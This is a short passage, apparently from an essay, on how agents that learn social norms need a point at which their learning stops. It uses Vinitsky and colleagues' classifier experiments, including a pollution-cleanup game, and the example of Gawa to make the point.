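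Designers would also have to decide when the learner should stop learning. Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their classifiers partway through training. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. This is possibly because the punishments stopped the bad behavior so effectively that the classifiers received no new examples of it, stopped classifying it as wrong and allowed it to return. But on Gawa, a frozen learner would hold young men to the standards their elders had defended when it arrived, even if most people had since changed their minds.
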